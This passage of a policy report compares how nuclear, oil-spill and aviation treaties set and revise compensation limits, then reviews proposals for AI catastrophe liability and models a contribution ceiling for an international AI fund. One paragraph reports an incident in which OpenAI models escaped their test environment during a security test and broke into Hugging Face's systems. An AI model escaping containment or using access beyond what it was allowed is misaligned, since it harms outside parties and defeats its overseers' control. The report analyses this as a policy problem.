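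Insurance was another difficulty. The protocols gave people 30 years instead of 10 to claim for injuries. In 2016 Shearman & Sterling's *Nuclear Liability in the UK* reported that insurers were unlikely to cover the longer period for the first two or three years. The British government expected operators' insurance to cost two to ten times as much as before. Shearman & Sterling expected the EU states to ratify in early 2017, almost five years before they did.

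At 2.5 per cent inflation a year, the €1.5 billion had lost 36 per cent of its real value by the day it took effect. No accident tested the old limits before then.

Ratification can be much faster when a treaty doesn't require all the existing members to join. The Supplementary Fund for oil spills opened less than two years after governments agreed to create it, because it needed only eight states that together received enough oil, and it bound only the states that joined. As a result, there are two tiers of coverage, and victims in most countries still have the lower limit.

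### Tacit acceptance in the oil-spill treaties

Maritime treaties often use tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect unless enough states object. The 1974 convention on safety at sea uses it for technical rules because its predecessor had required two thirds of the parties to accept each change, and none of the six sets of amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 came into force. Estrella Faria notes that few treaties have such a procedure.

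In the 1992 Fund, a quarter of the member states can propose a new compensation limit. At least six months later, the legal committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, votes on it. If two thirds of the members present and voting approve, states have 18 months to object. If fewer than a quarter do, the new limit takes effect after another 18 months. It then binds even the states that objected, unless they leave the fund.

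Governments accepted this loss of control because the treaty restricts how far and how often the limit can rise:

- The committee can't consider a new limit until five years after the last change took effect.
- The limit can't exceed the original 135 million SDR increased by 6 per cent a year, compounded from January 1993.
- It can never exceed three times the original, or 405 million SDR.

The committee used the procedure in October 2000, ten months after the *Erika* sank. It raised the limit by 50 per cent, from 135 million to 203 million SDR, effective 1 November 2003. This was the maximum allowed for seven full years of growth at 6 per cent a year (135 × 1.06⁷ = 203). Shipowners' highest limit rose by the same percentage.

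The limit has not risen since. Had the original 135 million risen with inflation of 2.5 per cent a year from 1992, it would now be about 313 million SDR. The treaty lets members vote for a limit of up to 405 million, so its cap has not prevented an increase. Tacit acceptance removes the wait for ratification, but a quarter of the members still have to want a change, and the states most worried about large spills already have the Supplementary Fund.

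### A simplified procedure that needs everyone

The nuclear compensation convention has a shorter procedure for changing its amounts, but it requires unanimity. Under Article XXV, in the text that the IAEA circulated in 1998, a third of the members can call a meeting. A proposal passes only if no member votes against it. Every member must then notify its acceptance within 36 months, or the amendment fails. If all members accept, the change takes effect 12 months later.

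A member's silence therefore blocks an increase, whereas in the oil fund it allows one. Suppose each member has a 95 per cent chance of completing its acceptance in time, and these chances are independent. All 12 present members would then finish in time in 54 per cent of cases, but 30 members would do so in only 21 per cent, so the amounts become harder to raise as the pool grows. The rule protects each member from having to contribute more than it has approved, which probably made the convention easier to join, but it also makes the 1997 amounts very hard to change.

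States can avoid the problem domestically by guaranteeing more than the treaty requires. In 2012 the experts advising the IAEA recommended setting national amounts well above the minimums and reviewing them regularly. Higher national amounts do not increase the international fund, whose charge of 300 SDR per unit of reactor capacity also dates from 1997.

### Automatic indexation

American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to raise the ceiling on reactor owners' deferred premiums in line with consumer prices at least once every five years, without a new vote. The ceiling for one accident was $95.8 million per reactor in 2005 and has been $158.026 million since 2023. At 2.5 per cent inflation, it can lose up to 12 per cent of its value between adjustments. By contrast, the original American limit of $560 million stayed the same from 1957 to 1982, while consumer prices more than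 tripled.

An international pool has no single price index to follow, but it can construct one from several countries' inflation rates, as the Montreal Convention of 1999 does for airlines' liability to passengers. Every five years the International Civil Aviation Organization averages inflation in the countries whose currencies make up the SDR. If prices have risen by more than 10 per cent since the last revision, it notifies states of higher limits, which take effect after six months unless a majority of states object within three months. For a passenger's death or injury, an airline can avoid liability above a set amount by proving it was not at fault. These revisions have raised that amount from 100,000 SDR to 151,880 SDR.

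| Procedure | Example | What has to happen | Time from decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification by existing members | Paris protocol of 2004 | Two thirds ratify | Almost 18 years |
| New optional treaty | Supplementary Fund | Eight states with enough oil join | Under 2 years |
| Simplified, unanimous | Nuclear compensation convention | Nobody votes against and all accept | Up to 4 years |
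| Tacit acceptance | 1992 Fund | Fewer than a quarter object | 3 years |
| Indexation with a veto | Montreal Convention | No majority objects | 6 months |
| Indexation by law | American reactor premiums | The regulator publishes the figure | No further vote |

Indexing a limit to prices preserves its purchasing power, but the possible loss may grow faster than prices. If the loss grows by 6 per cent a year and the limit by 2.5 per cent, the fraction of the loss that the limit covers halves in about 20 years. The United Nations recalculates its members' shares every three years instead of relying on an index, though members then argue over the shares again each time.

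### Ceilings designed to expire or loosen

A low contribution ceiling may be needed only at the start. In the five-member pool, A has 50 of the 100 units, and a redistributing ceiling of 30 per cent raises the other members' bills by 40 per cent. If new members bring another 50 units, A's uncapped share falls to a third, and the ceiling raises the other members' bills by only 5 per cent. Once the pool has 200 units, A's share is 25 per cent and the ceiling no longer affects anyone.

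An expiring ceiling lets A join a small pool without paying half of every loss, and it limits how long the other members subsidise A. But small states may wait to join until the surcharge ends. A treaty can reduce that temptation by taking effect only when enough states have joined, because if too many wait, there will be no pool to join.

A ceiling can expire on a fixed date or when membership reaches a threshold. If A's ceiling ended on a fixed date and nobody new had joined, A's bill for a $200 million loss would jump from $60 million to $100 million, and it might leave. A membership threshold protects A from this but could leave the others paying the surcharge indefinitely. The oil funds' ceiling expired at a set tonnage or on a set date, whichever came first, which favoured the other members. The nuclear convention loosens its ceiling in steps as reactor capacity grows, so no member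 faces a sudden jump.

Two nuclear treaties set fixed end dates for temporary concessions, which expired before any state could use them. The Paris protocol let newly joining states set operators' liability at €350 million instead of €700 million for five years from February 2004. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Brussels Supplementary Convention* (2020) notes that this period had expired and the protocol was still not in force. The nuclear compensation convention allowed a temporary guarantee of 150 million SDR until September 2007, but did not take effect until 2015. Such periods should begin when the treaty takes effect, as they did in the oil funds.

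Coverage limits can grow with membership too. The Brussels members' shared layer is €300 million for the present members, and a new member adds its own contribution on top. A state with 5 per cent of the existing members' combined output and 10 per cent of their reactor capacity would add €24.75 million:

300 × (0.35 × 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.10) = 24.75

Existing members pay no less than before, so victims get the whole benefit of the new member's money. Similarly, the 1992 Fund's limit rises to 300.74 million SDR whenever three member states together receive at least 600 million tonnes of oil in a year. India, Japan and South Korea received roughly 530 million tonnes in 2024, so the higher limit doesn't apply.

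### When the disaster comes first

The *Prestige* sank two years after the vote to raise the limit on oil-spill compensation and less than a year before the increase took effect, so the old limit applied to its victims' claims. That limit was 68 million SDR lower than the new one.

International law presumes that a treaty doesn't apply to events before it took effect, unless the parties intended otherwise. A risk pool has good reasons to follow that rule. Contributors budgeted for the old limit, and insurers charged premiums for it and have no duty to pay more. Members also know after a disaster who will receive the money. Raising the limit for future spills insures everyone, but raising it for the *Prestige* would have transferred money from oil companies around the world to claimants mainly in Spain. If members expected such transfers, they could no longer rely on a ceiling as the most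 they could owe, and some would not join.

The rule is harsh on victims because disasters usually persuade governments to raise limits, and the people harmed by the accident that reveals a limit to be too low gain nothing from the increase. Their own government can still help them, as Spain's did. A pool can reduce the problem by revising its limits on a schedule and shortening the wait between a vote and the new limit taking effect, but governments need part of that time to change their laws, and insurers need it to change their policies.

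### A risk whose size changes within months

Suppose the largest plausible loss doubles every year, and members vote for a limit that covers all of it on the day of the vote. The limit would cover 71 per cent of the loss if it took effect after six months, 12.5 per cent after three years, and almost nothing after 18 years. Raising the limit by 6 per cent a year, the maximum for the oil fund, would be far too slow to keep up, and so would raising it in line with consumer prices.

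Limits in annual insurance contracts change faster than those in treaties. CCRIF raised its maximum for each policy by a third within about 15 months, and shipowners' clubs renegotiate their reinsurance every year. But insurers can also withdraw cover when a risk grows, as they did for terrorism after 2001, so compensation for victims cannot depend on annual contracts alone.

For a risk of this kind, the best design would be a treaty that sets a range for the limit and lets a governing board move the limit within that range by majority vote, for future events only. Parliaments would approve the top of the range as their maximum exposure. Members could change the range itself by tacit acceptance. If changing the range takes three years and the loss doubles annually, the top must be at least eight times the bottom, for example $1 billion to $8 billion. If the change instead needed ratification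 and took 18 years, the top would have to be about 262,000 times the bottom, which no parliament would approve.

A formula could replace some of the board's votes if members can measure something that grows with the risk. The nuclear fund already grows by 300 SDR plus 10% for each new megawatt of thermal reactor capacity, without an amendment. But a formula is less useful when its measure tracks the risk poorly, and a new kind of risk may grow for reasons the measure leaves out.

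Raising a limit also requires funds to cover it. British insurers had almost 18 years' notice of the 2004 protocols, yet when these took effect the government still had to sell operators an indemnity for injury claims made after 10 to 30 years, according to a ministerial statement by Hands (2021), in *Thursday 16th December 2021*. The operators' own limit was previously £140 million, according to the UK government's *Ratification of the UK's Nuclear Third-Party Liability Regime* (2022), and is rising to €1.2 billion in stages over five years. If a board doubled a limit in six months, it would need members or a state backstop ready to pay the difference until insurers could cover it.

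## What has been proposed for AI risk, and the limits proposed

No international pool for AI losses appears to exist in late 2026, and governments do not seem to be negotiating one. Their talks concern preventing harm. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission want mandatory testing of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and possibly an international oversight body. A compensation fund would need agreement on which events it covers, but governments and companies are still divided over the risks, the safeguards and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

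Current commitments don't seem to include a duty to pay for losses either. A new American accord with AI companies is voluntary, and the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The directive would have made it easier for victims to sue, but would not have created a fund. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss renewed calls for such a law.

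Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks to other fields for models for handling AI risk. Nuclear treaties divide losses into layers and make one operator liable. International schemes for COVID-19 vaccines compensated injured people without proof of fault, even in countries with weak courts. The IMF is an example of how governments can act together when a crisis moves quickly. Tran expects a system for AI risk to combine several of these features but chooses not to propose an institution because the political obstacles are so large. The United States and China are rivals in AI, and each has reasons to avoid paying for harm abroad. Minimum sums like those in the European nuclear treaties could also exclude poorer countries.

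### What insurers exclude or limit

Without a pool, victims depend on what the responsible company and its insurers can pay. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers cutting back their coverage. Some exclude AI from general business policies, and others cover it only up to a small part of the policy's total limit.

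More than 60 American insurers applied to exclude AI in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone could be enough to exclude a claim. AIG, however, has said that it has no current plans to use such exclusions.

CSIS also reproduces a chart showing how eight kinds of corporate insurance treat 14 AI risks. Cover is available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in 90. The count somewhat overstates the gap because it includes combinations nobody expects to be covered, such as a patent dispute under an employment policy.

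Many businesses still have cover for AI risks that their insurers never meant to insure. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) is in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers have not charged for this risk and can remove the cover when a policy comes up for renewal.

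Specialist AI policies offer at most $25 million to $50 million of cover per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that its competitor Anthropic agreed to pay in a single copyright settlement. Anthropic is funding that settlement itself.

AI companies also limit what their customers can recover from them. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million could recover at most $100,000. OpenAI separately protects customers against intellectual property claims. The contract doesn't bind an injured outsider, who can still sue either company.

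Insurers worry most that one faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once. Trout and colleagues say that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) gives the example of a failure that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and costs each affected customer $50,000 on average. For an insurer with 100,000 customers, the expected cost is $50 million a year, or $500 per customer. But if the failure happens, the insurer owes $5 billion at once, 100 times the expected annual cost. The paper recommends private insurance for ordinary harm and a public or pooled layer for failures of this kind.

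An incident in July 2026 showed how an outsider can suffer a loss without a contract to rely on. During a security test, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed by the time of the CSIS report. Days before the break-in became public, the organisation that writes standard American insurance policy wording had confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

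### The main proposals

The proposals differ in who pays and who is left with losses above the limit. Only two of them come with figures.

| Proposal | Who pays | Limit | Who bears losses above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited developer liability | The developer, through compulsory insurance | A legal cap, with $200 billion mentioned as an example | The government, where it agrees to |
| Industry mutual with other layers | Insurers, AI companies jointly, and investors | Layers with no stated amounts | The government |
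| Shared residual liability | The responsible company, then its competitors | No stated maximum per company | Victims, if the industry can't pay |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | $350–500 million at first | The developer or its victims |
| Unlimited strict liability | The developers of the model | None | Victims, if the developers go bankrupt |

### A legal cap with compulsory insurance

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes making frontier developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove fault. It would also be exclusive, so they could claim only from the developer, not from companies that used its model. In return, the law would cap the developer's liability and require insurance.

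One reason Trout gives for compulsory insurance is that the companies that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay now, based on somebody else's estimate of the risk, before an accident shows which estimate was right. This reason applies regardless of how much a company could pay after an accident.

He suggests that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful. He offers no calculation for the figure, so it is best read as a rough order of magnitude. It is also far more than insurers can provide. In 2025 Trout used about $20 billion as a sum that insurers could feasibly cover entirely or mostly. That is 67 times OpenAI's reported cover, and with a $200 billion cap a developer would still have to find at least $180 billion elsewhere.

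Lowering the cap to $20 billion would make full insurance possible, but it would weaken a developer's reasons to limit the damage from an accident. Trout expects governments to reinsure or indemnify the risks that insurers can't take. His proposal therefore needs a large public layer unless the companies can cover those risks themselves.

Making one party liable is also harder for AI than for reactors. Tran points out that many companies may contribute to an AI system, and that the one closest to the victim may be a small business with little money. Making the frontier developer liable avoids that problem, because there are few such companies and most are large. This works less well when someone else has modified a model that the developer released for anyone to download.

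### An industry mutual and catastrophe bonds

Trout and colleagues propose filling part of the gap with a mutual insurer owned by the frontier AI companies. Their report's 37 authors include people from insurance companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, though each author does not necessarily endorse every claim. A separate article, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026), argues that the mutual would also enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared research.

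The larger report proposes that private insurers and the industry bear the first layers of a loss and the government covers the rest. Losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. As a rule of thumb, the report treats anything above $50 billion as a "societal-scale" risk that needs mostly public money.

The report presents these layers only as an illustration and sets no maximum for what a member would owe the mutual. That maximum would matter a lot in such a small group. Suppose five companies agreed to cover the layer from $20 billion to $50 billion in equal shares. Each would owe $6 billion if a loss used up the layer. If the company that caused the loss went bankrupt, the other four would owe $7.5 billion each, or the mutual would be $6 billion short.

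Catastrophe bonds, like the one Jamaica used for hurricanes, could bring in money from outside the industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers pay investors a yearly return, with a surcharge for those that do badly in an independent safety rating.

The proposal estimates the size of the market from what developers might be willing to pay. If five companies each paid $10 million a year and investors wanted a return of 10 to 14 per cent, the bonds could raise about $350 million ($50 million ÷ 0.14) to $500 million ($50 million ÷ 0.10). The market might later grow to $3–5 billion. These returns are based on an expected loss of 2 per cent of investors' money a year, so developers would pay five to seven times the expected loss. Jamaica pays about 2.7 times the expected loss on its new bond.

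Under a bond, the developer owes only the yearly payment, and victims can receive no more than investors have deposited. At the proposed rates, $50 billion of cover would cost $5–7 billion a year. Investors may be reluctant to provide that much, because a serious AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares.

The other difficulty is deciding when the bond should pay out. Paying only after a court awards damages is accurate but slow. The bond could instead pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources without permission, but that event might not match the harm people suffer. AI Frontiers suggests combining the two by setting money aside after a specified technical failure and paying it out once a court has confirmed liability. This would protect the money, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

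### Charging the other AI companies

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, according to a formula based on measures such as computing power and revenue from AI. This would give each company a financial reason to watch its competitors and share safety tools with them.

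Friedman gives no maximum contribution for any one company, but in the American insurance guaranty funds that serve as the model, states commonly cap an insurer's yearly contribution at 1 or 2 per cent of its premiums.

Suppose an accident causes $100 billion of damage and the responsible company can pay $40 billion. Four competitors with risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10 would owe $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion of the remaining $60 billion. If the law limited each company to $18 billion, the riskiest competitor would save $6 billion, a quarter of its share. Either victims would go without that money, or the two safest companies would pay it, raising their bills by a third, to $16 billion and $8 billion. Rewarding safety is one of the formula's main purposes, and a ceiling in dollars would undo part of that reward.

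Without a ceiling on contributions, a company could go bankrupt over an accident it did not cause. Investors might also refuse to fund a small, careful company that could owe billions for a larger competitor's mistake.

If others pay part of the cost, the responsible company could become less careful. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after that company has used up everything it has. But Friedman worries that bankruptcy could send its staff and technology to less careful owners, and suggests alternatives such as starting the shared payment at a fixed sum or letting a public authority decide when it starts. These could prevent bankruptcy but would give the company more incentive to take risks. To offset that, Friedman suggests treating the others' money as a loan that the company must repay.

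The successful American bank schemes of the nineteenth century support Friedman's view that a small group with unlimited shared liability will monitor its members. Those schemes also had boards that could inspect and close a bank. AI companies would have to negotiate similar powers over one another, and Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from competition law to allow this. A national law would have trouble collecting from foreign companies, so competitors abroad could cause part of the risk without helping to pay for it.

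### The case for unlimited liability

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill for American states that has no cap. The institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, argues that developing frontier AI, like storing explosives, is dangerous even when a company takes precautions. It also argues that victims can't see a developer's design and safety decisions, so requiring them to prove negligence would leave many without compensation.

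The bill covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes at least $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over 12 months. Smaller incidents would remain under ordinary law. On the facts known so far, these include the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A fixed threshold may miss dangerous models as developers learn to train them with less computation.

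Under the full text from the Future of Life Institute (2026), developers that contributed to the same model are jointly liable. Suppose one company trained a model, another developed it further, and it caused $10 billion of harm. Victims could collect the whole sum from either company. If the first paid and the second was responsible for 30 per cent of the harm, the first could try to recover $3 billion from the second. If the second was bankrupt, the first would bear that $3 billion too. Joint liability works like a redistribution rule among the developers of one model, whereas Friedman's scheme would charge the whole industry.

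Under the bill, a developer that releases a model for anyone to download would stay liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm, even if others had modified the model. The bill would also cancel contracts that make customers cover a frontier developer's liability.

Unlimited liability lets victims claim all their losses, but they can collect only what the company is able to pay. If a company can pay $40 billion, victims of a $100 billion disaster receive 40 per cent of their losses whether the law sets no cap or a cap of $200 billion. Requiring that company to carry insurance would help victims more than removing the cap.

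The institute's list of key provisions does not include compulsory insurance. A law could require insurance up to a fixed sum and leave liability above it unlimited, as Japan's nuclear law does. This would guarantee victims some money while keeping a rich developer liable for the rest. Insurers would know their maximum loss, but developers would not know theirs. Trout's objection would still apply, since he expects very high liability to discourage useful AI development, but no evidence shows how strong that effect would be.

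### Private profits and public losses

In most of the capped proposals, the government is the payer of last resort. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, to be introduced in stages. It would work like the American terrorism programme, with insurers bearing losses up to an industry-wide amount before public money is available. CSIS warns against copying nuclear law closely. A nuclear accident happens at one known site, but a defective AI model could cause losses in thousands of businesses at once, which makes it harder to decide whether the losses count as one event.

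Tran objects that public compensation schemes "risk socializing losses while leaving profits privatized". Governments helped vaccine makers because mass vaccination protected everyone, and they rescue financial systems because a collapse would hurt everyone. The case for protecting AI companies is weaker because they develop AI mainly for commercial gain. Tran makes an exception where a government is closely involved in creating the risk, for example by deploying the AI system itself.

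Trout and colleagues reply that governments already carry this risk, because after a large enough disaster they will help victims and perhaps rescue companies, whatever they said beforehand. A backstop agreed in advance at least lets the government charge premiums and demand security measures in return. They note that the American nuclear scheme has earned the government a small net income, while the terrorism programme is a subsidy and may have made policyholders less careful.

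This is a good argument for charging for a backstop, but governments may still charge too little. AI companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for a low premium, and nobody has the loss data to prove that it is too low. Tran's objection therefore applies most strongly to a free backstop and, to a lesser extent, to a cheap one.

A national backstop would also leave foreign victims unsure of being compensated. If an American model caused losses in Kenya, American taxpayers might not want to pay for them, and Kenya's government and insurers might not be able to. None of the proposals with a government layer explains how several governments would divide the cost of such losses.

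### Harm that money can't repair

Compensation works best for losses that money can cover, such as property damage, lost income, medical bills and the cost of restoring computer systems. It can support the family of someone who has died, but it can't undo the death. The proposals above are useful mainly for disasters that leave courts, banks and most of the economy working.

Risk-sharing pools become less useful as a disaster spreads. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion of direct health-related losses in the United States alone, 200 times the $50 billion they expect to be the limit of private insurance. A fund of $1 trillion, far larger than any in these proposals, would pay about $125 to each of the world's 8 billion people. A pool also relies on members that escaped a loss to help those that did not, so it does little good if a disaster hits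 every country at once.

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5 per cent. Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so a developer's expected compensation bill for it is zero, however high the legal limit. A lasting loss of control over AI would raise similar problems even if people survived, because money would not restore control and there might be no courts able to enforce a claim.

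Payments before a disaster could still affect behaviour. Trout describes insurance premiums for extinction risk as a tax on dangerous activity, since the insurance would never pay out. Setting the tax would be very difficult because no record of past losses could establish the probability of extinction. A regulator that valued the loss at $1,000 trillion and put its yearly chance at one in a million would charge $1 billion a year. If it put the chance at one in 10,000, it would charge $100 billion.

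Trout and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to charge developers after near misses. Suppose an AI system causes $20 million of damage, and a court finds that the same failure had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The court could add $1 billion in punitive damages, the expected cost of the catastrophe that was avoided. This would collect money while the company could still pay and might persuade others to prevent the same failure. But it works only if a smaller accident happens first and a court can estimate how close that accident came to something much worse.

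## Working out a contribution ceiling for an international AI fund

A hypothetical fund can show what a contribution ceiling would do if governments tried to share the cost of AI losses. Its member states pay public money after an AI accident, and its ceiling comes from the nuclear compensation convention. Everything else is an assumption, including that the leading AI powers would join.

### What to divide the bill by

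Computing capacity is the closest equivalent to reactor capacity, the nuclear fund's main contribution base. Developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train advanced models and run them for the public, so a country with more chips can probably cause more harm. But the link is loose, because some chips are used for work that seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, Google and Meta also use their chips to recommend content and advertisements.

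Chips are fairly easy to trace because manufacturers package almost all the advanced ones in Taiwan, and customs records show where they go next. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), describes how Epoch AI used those records to estimate each country's share of AI computing power. But countries can still hide chips. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's computing power. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of those exports. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing power as lower bounds.

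The treaty would have to specify whether contributions depend on the number of chips or on computing power. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies more on slower chips. Charging per chip would raise its contribution by about 80 per cent compared with charging by computing power. The treaty would also have to specify whether chips count towards the country where they are located or their owner's country. In Abu Dhabi, for example, the local company G42 is building a 5-gigawatt campus that it will operate with several American companies. Counting by location would charge the United Arab Emirates for computing that American firms do there.

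Developers' revenue is easier to audit, but it leaves out models that companies give away or use only internally, and a multinational can record its sales in another country. The United States would probably object to this base even more than to computing capacity. Epoch found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

Usage comes closest to measuring how many people a faulty model could reach. But developers and cloud companies hold most of the usage records, and nobody can reliably count how much people use models they have downloaded. Countries that import AI would also object to paying for products they don't control.

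National income is the hardest contribution base to hide, and the UN already calculates it, but it is a poor measure of who creates the risk. At the rates set by the UN General Assembly, Japan and Germany would together pay 12.6 per cent of the bill. If contributions were instead based on computing capacity, as in the case below, all countries other than the United States and China would together pay less than that.

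### The central case

The calculation rests on five assumptions:

- Every country joins the fund.
- The United States has 75 per cent of the contribution base, China 15 per cent and all other countries together 10 per cent.
- The fund charges a fixed sum per unit of the base, which would raise 100 if there were no ceiling.
- No member pays more than its UN rate plus 8 percentage points, measured against that 100. The ceiling is therefore 30 for the United States and 28 for China.
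- The ceiling applies wherever the accident happens.

The shares are close to those Epoch AI estimated for large clusters of AI chips in May 2025, when the United States had about three quarters of the capacity and China 15 per cent.

If no one makes up the amount cut off by the ceiling, the United States pays 30, China 15 and the others 10 in total, so the fund collects 55. The United States still provides about 55 per cent of the money.

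If the other members must cover the 45 that the United States doesn't pay, they divide it in proportion to their shares of the base. China's bill would rise from 15 to 42 and the others' from 10 to 28. But China can't pay more than 28, so the remaining 14 also passes to the others, which end up paying 42 instead of 10.

The fund could also reach 100 without redistribution by charging 82 per cent more per unit. This would raise the formula total and therefore the American ceiling, which is a percentage of that total.

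| | United States | China | All others | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 75 | 15 | 10 | 100 |
| Ceiling, cut-off amount lost | 30 | 15 | 10 | 55 |
| Ceiling, cut-off amount lost, higher charge | 54.5 | 27.3 | 18.2 | 100 |
| Ceiling, cut-off amount redistributed | 30 | 28 | 42 | 100 |

Some of the smaller members could reach their own ceilings. The United Arab Emirates has a UN rate of 0.574 per cent, so its ceiling would be about 8.6. If it originally owed 3 of the others' 10 units, redistribution would raise its bill to 12.6 before the ceiling applied. The fund would then have to charge the remaining countries another 4, bringing their bills to almost five times their original contributions.

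The choice of rule also affects what a member gains by hiding chips. Suppose China hides 5 of its 15 units. If the amount above the ceiling is not collected, China saves 5, and the American ceiling falls by 1.5 because the total is smaller. The fund collects 48.5 instead of 55. If that amount is redistributed among the other members and the total is fixed at 100, China saves nothing, because it is still at its ceiling. Its bill would fall only if it hid more than 8 units.

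### Newer shares and other bases

Epoch estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. The American share of new capacity was reportedly higher in the first half of 2026, at 78 per cent. The table applies the same ceilings to these shares, assuming that China's share of the newest capacity is also 10 per cent. The revenue row assumes that the base includes only OpenAI, Anthropic and China's six leading firms.

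| Contribution base | Shares: US, China, others | Fund if cut-off amount is lost | Payments if redistributed: US, China, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 75, 15, 10 | 55 | 30, 28, 42 |
| Computing power added since 2022 | 72, 10, 18 | 58 | 30, 25, 45 |
| Computing power added in early 2026 | 78, 10, 12 | 52 | 30, 28, 42 |
| Half central case, half UN rates | 48.5, 17.5, 34 | 81.5 | 30, 23.8, 46.2 |
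| UN rates only | 22, 20, 58 | 100 | 22, 20, 58 |
| Revenue of eight developers | 91, 9, 0 | 39 | 30, 28, 0 |

The newer estimates of computing power change the fund by only a few points, so governments would not need exact figures to see the effect of the ceiling. The choice of base matters much more, because if contributions are based on revenue, the two countries can pay at most 58 between them and there is nobody else to charge.

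With UN rates alone, no country reaches a ceiling, but countries other than the United States and China together pay 58, more than in any of the other cases after redistribution. The two bases could be combined as a compromise. If computing capacity determined 15 per cent of each bill and UN rates the rest, the American share would be almost exactly 30 per cent without a ceiling.

### A high ceiling or a low one

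If any contribution above the ceiling is lost, no ceiling gives the central fund both enough money and independence from the United States. Suppose one ceiling applies to every member. At 50 per cent, the fund collects 75 and the United States provides two thirds of it. At 25 per cent, the fund collects 50 and the United States provides half. At 15 per cent, the American share falls to 37.5 per cent, but the fund collects only 40.

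The nuclear convention partly avoids this problem by exempting the state where the accident happens from the ceiling. An AI fund would first have to decide which state to exempt. An American company's model could run in a data centre in Abu Dhabi and cause losses in Kenya. If the treaty exempted the developer's home state, the fund would collect the full 100 after an accident with an American model, including 75 from the United States. The ceiling would then protect the United States only from the cost of accidents with other countries' models, which may not be enough to persuade it to join.

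### Charging companies instead

A fund could also charge the companies that own the chips, much as the oil funds charge companies that receive oil. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about 25 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

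A 30 per cent ceiling would have no effect on these companies because none of them has a share that large, although it costs the fund of states 45 per cent of its money. Suppose Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle each own 11.5 per cent, and every other company except Google owns less than 5 per cent. With a 15 per cent ceiling and no redistribution, only Google's bill falls, and the fund collects 90 per cent of the full amount. With a 10 per cent ceiling, Google and the other four each pay 10 per cent, and the fund collects 79 per cent. Redistributing the missing 21 per cent would raise every other company's bill by 72 per cent.

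Charging companies makes the fund less dependent on any one payer, but no less dependent on the United States. Even with the 10 per cent ceiling, the five American companies would provide 63 per cent of the money without redistribution and half with redistribution, and a single American law could stop all five from paying.

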